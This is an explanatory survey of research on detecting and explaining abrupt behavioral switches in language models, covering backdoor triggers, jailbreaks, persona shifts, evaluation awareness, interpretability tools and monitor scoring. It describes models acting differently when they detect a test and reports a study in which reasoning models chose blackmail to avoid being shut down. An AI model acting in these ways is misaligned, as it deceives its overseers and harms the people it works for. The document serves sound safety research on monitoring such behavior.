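# Detecting and explaining abrupt changes of behavior in language models

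## What a behavioral switch is and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior is mostly steady. For example, a chat assistant that has answered politely for ten turns will very likely do so on the eleventh. But sometimes a small change in the input moves the model from one way of behaving to another. Some AI safety researchers try to detect these shifts in behavior, find what differs inside the network when they happen, and build monitors that flag them.

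Gaperon, a family of English-French models, contains a harmless example of a behavioral switch that its makers deliberately built in for other researchers to study. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe adding 25,600 texts to the training data, each of which switches from English to French after three Latin words. One of these texts, which Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reprint with the Latin blanked out in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, announces a meeting about broadband. Its list of invitees is in English up to "foundations", where the Latin words appear, and the rest is in French, starting with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires". A model trained on such texts continues an English opening in English, but switches to French if the three words follow the opening.

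This is a regime switch, in which a small change in input, context or internal state moves the model from one stable pattern of behavior to another. One stray French word would not count, because the pattern has to last for a while. A plain request to answer in French also causes a regime switch. That switch is not a concern because the request explains it, but it is a useful comparison for a switch that nothing in the text explains.

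The definition covers only behavior. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses the stricter concept of a hidden state that takes one of a few discrete values, persists over time, governs how the network's internal activity develops, and can be identified from that activity. The existence of such a state is a hypothesis about the inside of the model, and it needs to be tested by experiment because a model could switch its output without one.

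### Four kinds of switch

Gaperon's switch to French is a backdoor, a behavior that someone has trained a model to show only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. The model acts normally on all other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. An attacker would presumably choose a more harmful behavior, such as writing unsafe code.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, and it requires no tampering with the model's training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, defines this formally. Given a harmful request P that the model refuses and a transformation T that rewrites it, the jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to T(P) fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P and never sees T(P), because the rewriting may have disguised the intent. A response that engages with the rewritten text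 but supplies nothing requested in P therefore does not count as a successful jailbreak.

A persona shift is a change in the character the model is acting as. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that a model first learns to play many characters by training on a very large body of text, and later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful AI Assistant. That character is only a default. A user can change it immediately by assigning the model another role, or the model can drift away from it over a long conversation.

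The last kind is the hardest to identify because nobody announces it. A model may act one way when its input looks like a test and another way when it looks like real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the recognition behind this difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally about being under evaluation from what it says or does about it. This matters in practice because developers decide whether to release a model partly based on test results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that these results can mislead in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

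### Three claims and the evidence for each

The explanation "something inside the model flipped and made it switch" contains three claims: the behavior changes abruptly, some internal variable changes with it, and that variable causes the behavior. Each claim needs its own evidence, but it is easy to assume the last two after observing only that the model switched.

To test the behavioral claim, a researcher needs many pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected cause, and a fixed rule for scoring the output. As controls, Lasnier and colleagues built ten fake Latin triggers for each language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one, to check whether other unusual Latin phrases would also produce the behavior. Even a perfect contrast between two conditions shows only that the behavior differs. To show that it changes abruptly, the researcher has to test intermediate conditions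 and see whether the rate of the behavior rises gradually or jumps.

Testing the claim about an internal variable requires access to the network's activations, its numerical state while it processes a text. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a quantity counts as readable if a linear classifier can recover it from the activations better than chance on examples that weren't used to fit the classifier. The informative readings are those from before the new behavior begins. Once Gaperon has written a few French words, many internal quantities will reflect that the text is now French, and a classifier that picks these up has found a consequence of the switch.

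Only intervention can support the claim that a direction inside a model causes its behavior. *Lagged Coupling* counts a direction as causal if an edit along it changes the model's answer by more than matched control edits do. Even a very accurate classifier is not enough, because a network may carry information that none of its later computation uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such a variable epiphenomenal, and treats reading and intervening together as a stronger test than either alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that inspecting the classifier's weights does not establish causality either, since the internal features that best match those weights may not be the ones the model relies on.

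A particular classifier can also miss a variable that drives behavior. A component can cause a behavior in two senses. It is necessary if removing it abolishes the behavior, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behavior. Experiments often establish only one of these.

### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes their parts. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gaperon's three Latin words become nine tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the eight-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, in which each vector has 4,096 entries and passes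 through 32 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. This running vector, one for each token position, is called the residual stream.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads, of which a layer has many, carry information between positions. At each position a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, and adds a mixture of their contents in proportion to the weights. Heads have no access to later positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to size. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this:

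new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

where the MLP works on the stream after attention has added its part. Because everything is addition, the vector at the end equals the original token vector plus the contributions of every head and MLP along the way, and a researcher can single out one contribution and study it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it, and starts again.

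Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look mostly for directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which some property of the text or behavior varies. The idea that concepts correspond to such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has known counterexamples, so a failed search for a direction does not show that the model lacks the information. A fuller explanation would identify a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that together produce a behavior.

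### The basic tools

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the residual stream has two entries instead of 4,096. Suppose also that the average activation at a chosen layer and token position is (1, 1) over English texts and (4, 5) over French texts.

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means:

v = mean(h | French) − mean(h | English) = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

Any two contrasting sets of texts can replace French and English. The "defection probes" that researchers use to look for hidden triggers are directions of this kind. In the French and English example, v has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8), the same direction with length 1. The projection of an activation onto u, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far the activation lies along that direction. The English average projects to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the French average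 to 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4.

A linear probe turns such a measurement into a classifier. It computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and converts it into a probability. Researchers normally fit w and b to labeled examples. In the toy case we can take w = u and put the boundary halfway between the averages, at 3.9, so b = −3.9. A new activation (2, 1) projects to 2.0, which is 1.9 below the boundary, and the standard logistic function converts that into a probability of 0.13 that the text is French. Careful researchers also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still does well, its accuracy comes more from its ability to fit arbitrary labels than from what the model represents.

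The example also shows that a probe can miss a large change in an activation. Adding (−4, 3) to the activation (2, 1) gives (−2, 4), a move of 5 units, equal to the distance between English and French. The projection is still −1.2 + 3.2 = 2.0, because the move is at right angles to u. This probe would not detect a trigger that moved activations in that direction, though the trigger could still change what the model writes.

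Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), which projects to 7.0, and the probe now gives French a probability of 0.96. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that steering changes what the model writes. To test that, researchers check whether the model starts writing French and whether a random direction of the same length fails to have that effect. They also check that the output stays coherent, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will damage the text.

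Ablation removes something to see whether the behavior needs it. To ablate a direction, subtract the activation's projection along it:

h − (h·u)u = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Researchers can ablate a direction by subtracting an activation's component along it, which leaves an activation with zero projection onto that direction. They also ablate whole components, for example by replacing a head's output with zero or with its average over many texts. If the behavior disappears, the model needed what they removed, provided the ablation didn't impair the model more generally. If the behavior persists, what they removed may still normally contribute to it, since the network may have another way to produce the same output.

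In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. There are three runs. The clean run contains the trigger and leads to French. The corrupt run has the trigger spoiled and leads to English. The patched run repeats the corrupt one, except that a single component receives its activation from the clean run. To score the result, take the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and call it LD:

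recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt)

If LD is 5 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run, patching that one component restores half of the effect. How the trigger is corrupted also matters. Random noise can make the model produce gibberish, so that the comparison is between French and gibberish. Kulumba and colleagues therefore also try replacing the trigger with common English words.

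All of these tools start from a contrast that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild h from that list. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second, with weight λ, keeps few features active at a time. People or other language models then name each feature based on the texts where it is strongest, but these names are guesses. Some features have no influence on the output, so an SAE supplies candidates to test with steering and ablation but cannot replace those tests.

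### Scoring a detector

A probe or an SAE feature produces a score, which a monitor must turn into a decision. AUROC, one of two measures of how good that decision can be, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three conversations containing a switch score 7, 5 and 3, and three harmless ones score 4, 2 and 1. The positive case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

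Raising an alarm requires a threshold, which AUROC does not involve. At a threshold of 3.9, the monitor catches two of the three switches and raises an alarm on one of the three harmless conversations. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, is therefore one third. When switches are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of a million conversations contain a switch, a monitor that catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1% will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which about 10,000 will be false. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still be useless at that ratio, so an AUROC reported without a false positive rate is of little help in predicting how well a detector will work in deployment.

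### The order of work

An investigation is safest in this order: measure, time, locate, test, monitor. Measuring comes first because better controls may make the apparent switch disappear, leaving nothing to explain. Timing means finding the turn, token or layer where the change first appears, and whether it lasts. This helps separate possible causes from consequences. The researcher can then locate a direction or set of components that changes at that point, and test it by steering, ablation or patching.

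*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) follows much of this sequence to study how models respond to pressure in a prompt. The study starts with paired prompts, with and without the pressure, and scoring categories that stay fixed once the main data collection begins. Then, in a model with open weights, it fits a probe to activations from before the response begins, injects the probe's direction, removes it, and repeats the intervention with a random direction of equal length. This last step depends on the earlier behavioral measurements, because without them the study would have nothing to compare the random direction with.

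The monitor comes last, though in principle it could come earlier, because a readable signal is enough to raise an alarm even if nobody has shown that the signal causes the behavior. But a signal that is only correlated with the behavior in the laboratory may not be correlated with it elsewhere, and the monitor would then miss the switch it was meant to detect.

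## Measuring how abrupt the change is

To find out how abruptly a behavior changes, a researcher varies the suspected cause in small steps and plots the probability of the behavior at each step. The result is a dose-response curve, a term borrowed from pharmacology. For language models, the dose is usually the number of examples in the prompt or the steering strength.

### Drawing the curve

An in-context example is a question and its answer, placed in the prompt before the real question. If the answers all fit a narcissistic character, for example, the model tends to answer the real question in character too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples and the steering strength together. They asked each model whether a given statement was something it would say. The answer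 was Yes or No, so they could read its probability directly from the model's output instead of sampling and judging responses. Yes was the in-character answer for half of the statements, so a model that always said Yes would score 50%. They tested 25 example counts between 0 and 128 and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples at each count.

Most behaviors involve more than a single word. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) steered models toward concepts such as joy, sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at each steering strength, and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped.

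Two numbers summarize an S-shaped curve: its midpoint, the dose at which the probability reaches 0.5, and its steepness at that dose. Steepness is the natural measure of abruptness, but it depends on how the researcher applies the dose. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent short and long time horizons, found that the same kind of steering produced steeper curves when applied at later layers. Steepness values are therefore hard to compare unless they were measured with the same layer and units of steering strength.

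The curve should also extend to doses large enough to make the model's output incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies where the behavior flips, where steering works best, and where the output collapses. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B along the direction that a single neuron writes to the residual stream while the model did sums. The model added the numbers at low doses and multiplied them at moderate doses, and its output began to become incoherent at the largest doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a strong enough steering vector dominates the residual stream, so that the output no longer depends on the prompt. A researcher who counts only refusals could mistake a broken model for a compliant one, because gibberish is not a refusal. Liu counts a flip only if the text at that dose is still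 coherent.

### How gradual evidence can look like a jump

Bigelow and colleagues explain the S-shape with a model of belief. "Belief" here just means a probability that they infer from the model's answers. They suppose that the language model weighs two hypotheses: c, that the answers in the text come from the target persona, and c′, that they don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of c after some examples are the prior odds multiplied by how much better c predicts those examples than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

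log-odds of c = log prior odds + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

The prior term is a constant, b, and is very negative for a persona that training has suppressed. The other term is the evidence from the examples. Every example fits c and contradicts c′, so an ideal reasoner in this setup would gain the same amount of evidence from each one, but language models gain less and less. Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated behavior follows a power law in the number of examples, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated this on Llama-3.1-8B. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The sum over N examples is approximately γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant.

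Steering enters through the linear representation hypothesis. Steering at strength m moves an activation's projection by the same amount whatever the prompt says. If the log-odds of the concept depend linearly on that projection, steering adds a fixed amount, a·m, and so acts like a change in the prior. The full model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability = σ(log-odds), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

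(One equation in the paper has a minus sign in front of the log-odds inside σ. With the usual definition of σ, that would make the behavior rarer as examples accumulate, which contradicts both the final model and the data.)

The two hypotheses are equally likely when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This has a positive solution only if a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the behavior already has a probability of at least 50% without any examples.

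As an invented example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The evidence from N examples is then 1.5 times the square root of N.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

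The formula changes smoothly, but someone who tested only 4 and 36 examples would see the behavior go from 5% to 95% and might report a switch. The first example adds 1.5 to the log-odds and raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.011. The tenth to sixteenth examples together add the same 1.5 and raise it from 0.18 to 0.50. Each of these later examples adds less to the log-odds than the first did, but raises the probability more, because σ is steepest where the log-odds are near zero.

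Steering at m = 1 moves the crossover from 16 examples to about 7. It adds 2 to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains, but the resulting change in probability varies. With no examples, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02, while with nine it rises from 0.18 to 0.62. A steering vector that seems useless on a short prompt can therefore change the model's usual answer on a longer one.

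### How well the belief model fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using five sets of persona questions: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each combination of language model and persona, they fitted the four constants to averaged answers, leaving out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicting the probabilities at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and almost the same for the other two. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

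Those correlations slightly overstate how accurate the predictions are, since many of the points lie on long plateaus near 1. The crossover is harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Both tests hold out steering strengths but not personas, so they show that the rest of a curve can be predicted once part of it is known, but not that the crossover for a new behavior can be predicted without measuring that behavior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already found that a related Bayesian formula predicts when examples will bring back behavior that safety training suppressed, so more than one experiment supports the general approach.

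The model covers only two competing hypotheses, whereas a real assistant may drift into any of many characters. It fails at high steering strengths, where answers tend toward chance however many examples the prompt contains. In some language models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The fits use averages over 100 sequences, so they don't show whether any single sequence follows the smooth curve.

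### Tipping points from competition for attention

A rival account looks for the tipping point in the attention mechanism. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived an exact formula for a single, simplified attention head, with a numerical example but no test on a real language model. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, extended it to whole models by approximation. Their dose is the amount of text the model has already written, and the formula predicts how much good output comes before the first bad output. (Locating the change within an actual response is a separate problem.)

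Let the vector B stand for good content, D for bad content, and P₁, P₂ and so on for the items in the conversation so far. The head forms a weighted average of everything in the context, and the next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with that average. Each prompt item favors B by P·B − P·D, weighted by exp(P·B/T), where T is a scaling constant. Each B already written favors D by B·D − B·B, weighted by exp(B·B/T). If that difference is positive, good output gradually uses up the prompt's initial advantage, and the output tips after n* items:

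n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)], rounded up

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral prompt item A = (0.4, −0.3). Suppose the conversation so far is A, C, C, A, and T = 1 for simplicity. If C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward D, the formula gives 0.14, so the output tips after one good item. If C = (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3, so the output tips after the fourth.

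The evidence for this formula is much weaker than the evidence for the belief model. Johnson and Huo tested it on 18 combinations of model and prompt, using six small models of 124 to 410 million parameters. They report 16 correct predictions, but always predicting immediate tipping would have given 13, only three fewer. Few of the cases involved delayed tipping, which is the more interesting prediction. "Bad" output also included off-topic and degenerate text, which small models produce readily, so some of these tipping points may not be switches between two stable patterns of behavior. The derivation treats all the heads and layers as one effective head and represents good and bad content by averages of six phrases each. It mishandles negation, counting "The Earth is not flat" as bad because its words lie close to those of the false claim.

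In both accounts, a quantity inside the model changes gradually, and the visible jump comes from how that quantity turns into output. In the attention formula, the jump depends on the model always choosing the higher-scoring option. Many experiments also use this rule, so a researcher can produce a jump by accident.

### How measurement creates or hides sharpness

Yes/no judges are the most common source of jumps created by the measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism: if a test records only whether a score exceeds a threshold, the result can change sharply while the score changes smoothly. For example, if responses to a jailbreak rise from 0.20 to 0.30 on a scale of harmfulness as the dose increases, a threshold of 0.25 changes them all from failures to successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses this threshold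 for one of the automatic judges it compares, and counts responses that humans labeled "partially successful" as successes. Researchers can check whether the threshold is producing a jump by keeping the raw scores, redrawing the curve with several thresholds, and seeing whether the jump moves with them.

Requiring an exact match has a similar effect, because every token must be right. If the model gets each of 20 tokens right with probability 0.8, it produces the whole string about 1% of the time. Raising the per-token probability to 0.98 increases this to about 67%. Liu scored the switch from addition to multiplication by exact match, so some of its sharpness may come from the scoring. Still, scoring can't explain every abrupt change. In the related debate over abilities that appear suddenly during training, Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric accounts for some cases but others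 remain sharp on continuous measures.

Judges also make mistakes, and these usually flatten the curve. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate θ and the rate the judge reports:

reported rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of true positives that the judge recognizes and q₀ the share of true negatives. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rise from 0.18 to 0.82 is measured as a rise from 0.41 to 0.79, and the measured rate never falls below 0.30, even if the behavior never occurs. To correct for this, a researcher can have people label a sample of responses, estimate q₀ and q₁ from the labels, and solve the equation for θ. The sample should include responses from around the crossover, where borderline cases are likely to be most common and the judge may be less accurate.

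Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, makes the curve look steeper. In the invented example above, if the behavior depended on a single Yes or No, a greedy model would never show it at 15 examples and always show it at 17, though the probability had barely changed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much variation greedy decoding hides. He gave four models 876 harmful requests and classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B's classification varied between repeated runs for 5.1% of requests. With sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens according to their actual probabilities, it varied for 23.6%. Greedy runs should in principle be identical, and Larsen attributes their remaining variation to rounding differences on the hardware and an inconsistent judge. Researchers can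 avoid the distortion from greedy decoding by reading the token probabilities directly or by sampling repeatedly at each dose.

Sampling can also miss changes, however. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, a behavior can become much more likely and still be too rare to appear in a sample. In the invented example, going from no examples to four covers half the distance to the crossover in log-odds, but raises the probability to only 0.05. Thirty-two samples would typically contain one or two instances of the behavior, and about a fifth of the time they would contain none. The sampled curve would then look flat until shortly before it rose sharply. At the crossover, 32 samples give a standard error of about 0.09, so small steps in the curve there may be noise.

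Averaging can make an abrupt change look gradual, or a gradual one look abrupt. If 100 prompts each switch completely, but at different numbers of examples between 6 and 30, the average changes gradually. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) similarly found that apparently gradual progress in learning grammar concealed several sudden improvements on subsets of the data. Conversely, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if easy cases get worse while hard ones improve, the total can stay flat and then suddenly rise.

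Plotting each prompt separately shows how the probabilities are distributed near the crossover, which an average hides. An average of 0.5 could mean that every prompt gives a probability of 0.5, or that half give probabilities near 0 and half near 1. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined the distribution across training runs that differed only in their random seed, and found that the results fell into separate clusters even with a continuous measure of error. The averaged curves from Bigelow and colleagues can't show which of the two happens as examples accumulate in a prompt.

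All of these checks assume that the researcher has picked the right behavior to score. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024) avoids that choice by measuring the statistical distance between the model's output distributions at different settings. A transition then shows up as an unusually fast change in the distribution around a particular setting, regardless of which behavior changes.

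### Boundaries inside the model

Some evidence of sharpness could not have been created by a judge or decoding rule. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations along smooth paths and measured how much the output of later layers changed. The output changed little around activations from real text, in regions they call basins. Between two such activations there was usually a barrier, where a small step changed the output a lot. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals mostly lay in one basin and those from compliant answers in another. Pushing only the first token of a response into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

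The refusal result is based on a few illustrated prompts. The evidence on language is more substantial. Choosing the steering strength separately for each token, so that the token's activation landed in the Chinese basin, produced Chinese more often than the best fixed strength did.

Basins are compatible with a smooth curve, since the layers still compute a continuous function, but they suggest a different shape from the belief model's. Plotting log-odds against steering strength would help distinguish them. The belief model predicts a straight line, while basins suggest little change at first and then a steep section at the boundary. So far, a straight line has fit the data well at moderate strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found the effect roughly linear between −1 and 1, and *Time in the Residual Stream* got a nearly perfect fit to 468 steering curves using a logistic function, which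 is a straight line in log-odds.

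## Finding when the switch happens and whether it lasts

A dose-response curve shows how much of a cause it takes to trigger a switch, but not where in a response the switch happens. A model can start a response with several outcomes still possible and settle on one partway through. That point is hard to find from the finished text, because the first openly harmful sentence may come well after the model has become nearly certain to write it. A researcher also needs to know whether the new behavior lasts once its cause is removed. If it doesn't, the model may just have been responding to its input.

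### Locating the switch by resampling

To resample a response, a researcher cuts it off after some token and has the model write the rest again many times. The share of continuations that end in a given outcome estimates the probability of that outcome given the text up to the cut. Repeating this at successive cuts produces a curve of that probability over the course of the response.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has complied with a request it usually refuses. A researcher cuts the response at five places and draws 20 continuations from each, of which 1, 1, 2, 17 and 18 comply. Something between the third and fourth cuts seems to have decided the outcome. To test this, the researcher can work out how probable the counts are under two explanations. If the rate of compliance never changed, the best estimate of it is 39 out of 100. The logarithm of the probability of the data,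 leaving out a constant that is the same for both explanations, is then

39 ln 0.39 + 61 ln 0.61 = −66.9

If the rate changed after the third cut, the best estimates are 4 out of 60 before it and 35 out of 40 after it:

4 ln(4/60) + 56 ln(56/60) + 35 ln(35/40) + 5 ln(5/40) = −29.8

Two rates fit better by about 37 nats (natural-log units), so they make these counts about 10¹⁶ times as probable.

Some of that advantage is automatic, because two adjustable rates can never fit worse than one. A Bayesian comparison corrects for this by averaging over all possible rates, instead of using the best-fitting ones, and over the four possible break points. If we treat every rate as equally likely beforehand, the advantage falls to about 33 nats, which is still overwhelming.

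A step can fit better than a constant rate even if the change was gradual, so the researcher should also try a steady rise. The best straight line through these five rates fits about 10 nats worse than the step. But the rate could still have climbed gradually between the third and fourth cuts, which may be hundreds of tokens apart. Cutting at every token between them would test this.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took a response that GPT-3.5 wrote with greedy decoding and resampled it from every token position. At each position, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten, and drew 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by the probability of the text that led to them to get an outcome distribution for each position.

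They then used Bayesian change-point detection, which splits a curve into segments, fits a separate line to each, and estimates how many breaks there are and where. They accepted a break if the data favored at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9, or about 2.2 nats. For simplicity, the method reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start. This can hide a switch. If a model favors answer A, then B, then C, B and C are the same distance from A, so the change from B to C leaves no break in the curve.

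The share of responses with at least one break varied widely among the seven tasks, each with 30 questions. It was 0% for tracking a coin flip, 7% for writing a short story, 43% for a broad set of exam questions, and 63% for joining the last letters of four names. In one response, the model had to identify an actress born on a particular date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara instead. Nearly all continuations from that point gave Mia Sara as the final answer. Other breaks came at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

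A response can also pass a point where sampling a different token would have led to a very different outcome. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a response would reach its end without sampling any such token. (The quantity they describe is the product of one minus the risk at each token, but their printed formula is one minus the product of the risks, which would rise as risks accumulate.) The average chance was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task, so a single response is weak evidence of what a model usually does with a prompt.

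Different wording alone does not establish a fork. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a committee of language-model agents deliberated for 20 rounds. The experiment made small changes to activations at points where the two most probable tokens were nearly tied. Of 15 runs in which these changes altered the text, only three ended in a different final decision.

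### Cheaper curves and more serious behavior

Analyzing one response in the GPT-3.5 study took about a million tokens. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needed fewer. They first sampled 1,000 continuations per token to see what the curves look like without sampling noise. The curves were smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few forks. The jaggedness of curves based on fewer samples was mostly noise, and it shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as independent sampling predicts. This is good evidence that abrupt changes within a response are real and that most tokens matter little.

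Their estimator uses that pattern by finding likely breaks, then pooling the counts from neighboring positions within each segment between breaks, with more weight on nearer positions. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was as accurate overall as using 3.3 times as many samples without pooling. With 100 continuations, it gave no advantage.

The savings are smallest at the largest forks, which matter most for studying regime switches. At these forks, where the outcome distribution shifted by at least 0.20 between neighboring positions, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw counts. Cutting only every 16 tokens effectively missed the forks. A sensible compromise would be to use the estimator to find stretches that may contain a fork, then resample those heavily. Bigelow and colleagues tested only two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, so the savings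 may differ for open-ended behavior.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied resampling to a more serious choice, whether to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They gave this scenario to four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. From each model they collected 20 lines of reasoning that led to blackmail, and they drew 100 continuations per sentence. The models often expressed a removed sentence's idea again later, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the text. With this method, sentences that formed a plan had the largest effect on the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation had almost none, although a reader might well have taken them for the turning point.

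Resampling is useful for examining a response afterward, but it is too slow to raise an alarm while the model is still generating. Reading the model's activations might be faster. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that activations partway through the reasoning contain information about which behavior will follow.

### Why the decisive stretch can be short

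Li, Karan and Chen (2025) explain abrupt commitment in *Blink of an eye* without assuming anything about a model's internal workings. They treat a model's possible responses as a mixture of several kinds, and imagine deleting the last tokens of a response and letting the model rewrite them. The new response will usually be of the same kind if the deletion is short, but if the whole response is deleted, each kind is as likely as it was at the start. A critical window is the stretch of text over which, as more is deleted, the rewrites change from mostly the same kind to the original mix.

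Suppose that a model's responses to a question are refusals, right answers and wrong answers. After ten tokens, refusals may already be recognizable while right and wrong answers still begin alike. Rewriting a right answer from that point should then produce the normal mix of right and wrong answers, but almost no refusals. Li, Karan and Chen prove a precise version of this. They measure the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the openings of right answers differ from those of all answers by at most ε, and the openings of answers differ from those of refusals by at least 1 − ε², then

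distance from the normal mix of answers ≤ ε × [1 + max(1, W)/√2]

where W is the number of refusals per answer. With ε = 0.05 and equal numbers of answers and refusals, the distance is at most 0.085.

A single token can end the uncertainty if it is common in one kind of response and rare in the other. For example, suppose the probability of compliance is 0.05 before some token. If that token is 300 times as likely in a compliant response as in a refusal, the odds of compliance rise from 1 to 19 to about 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.94. The belief model of in-context examples uses the same arithmetic, but the evidence here comes from the model's own words. If each step supplies only weak evidence, the window is longer. In a simplified model of problem solving, Li and colleagues show that halving the difference between a good and a bad solver at each step makes the window four times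 as long.

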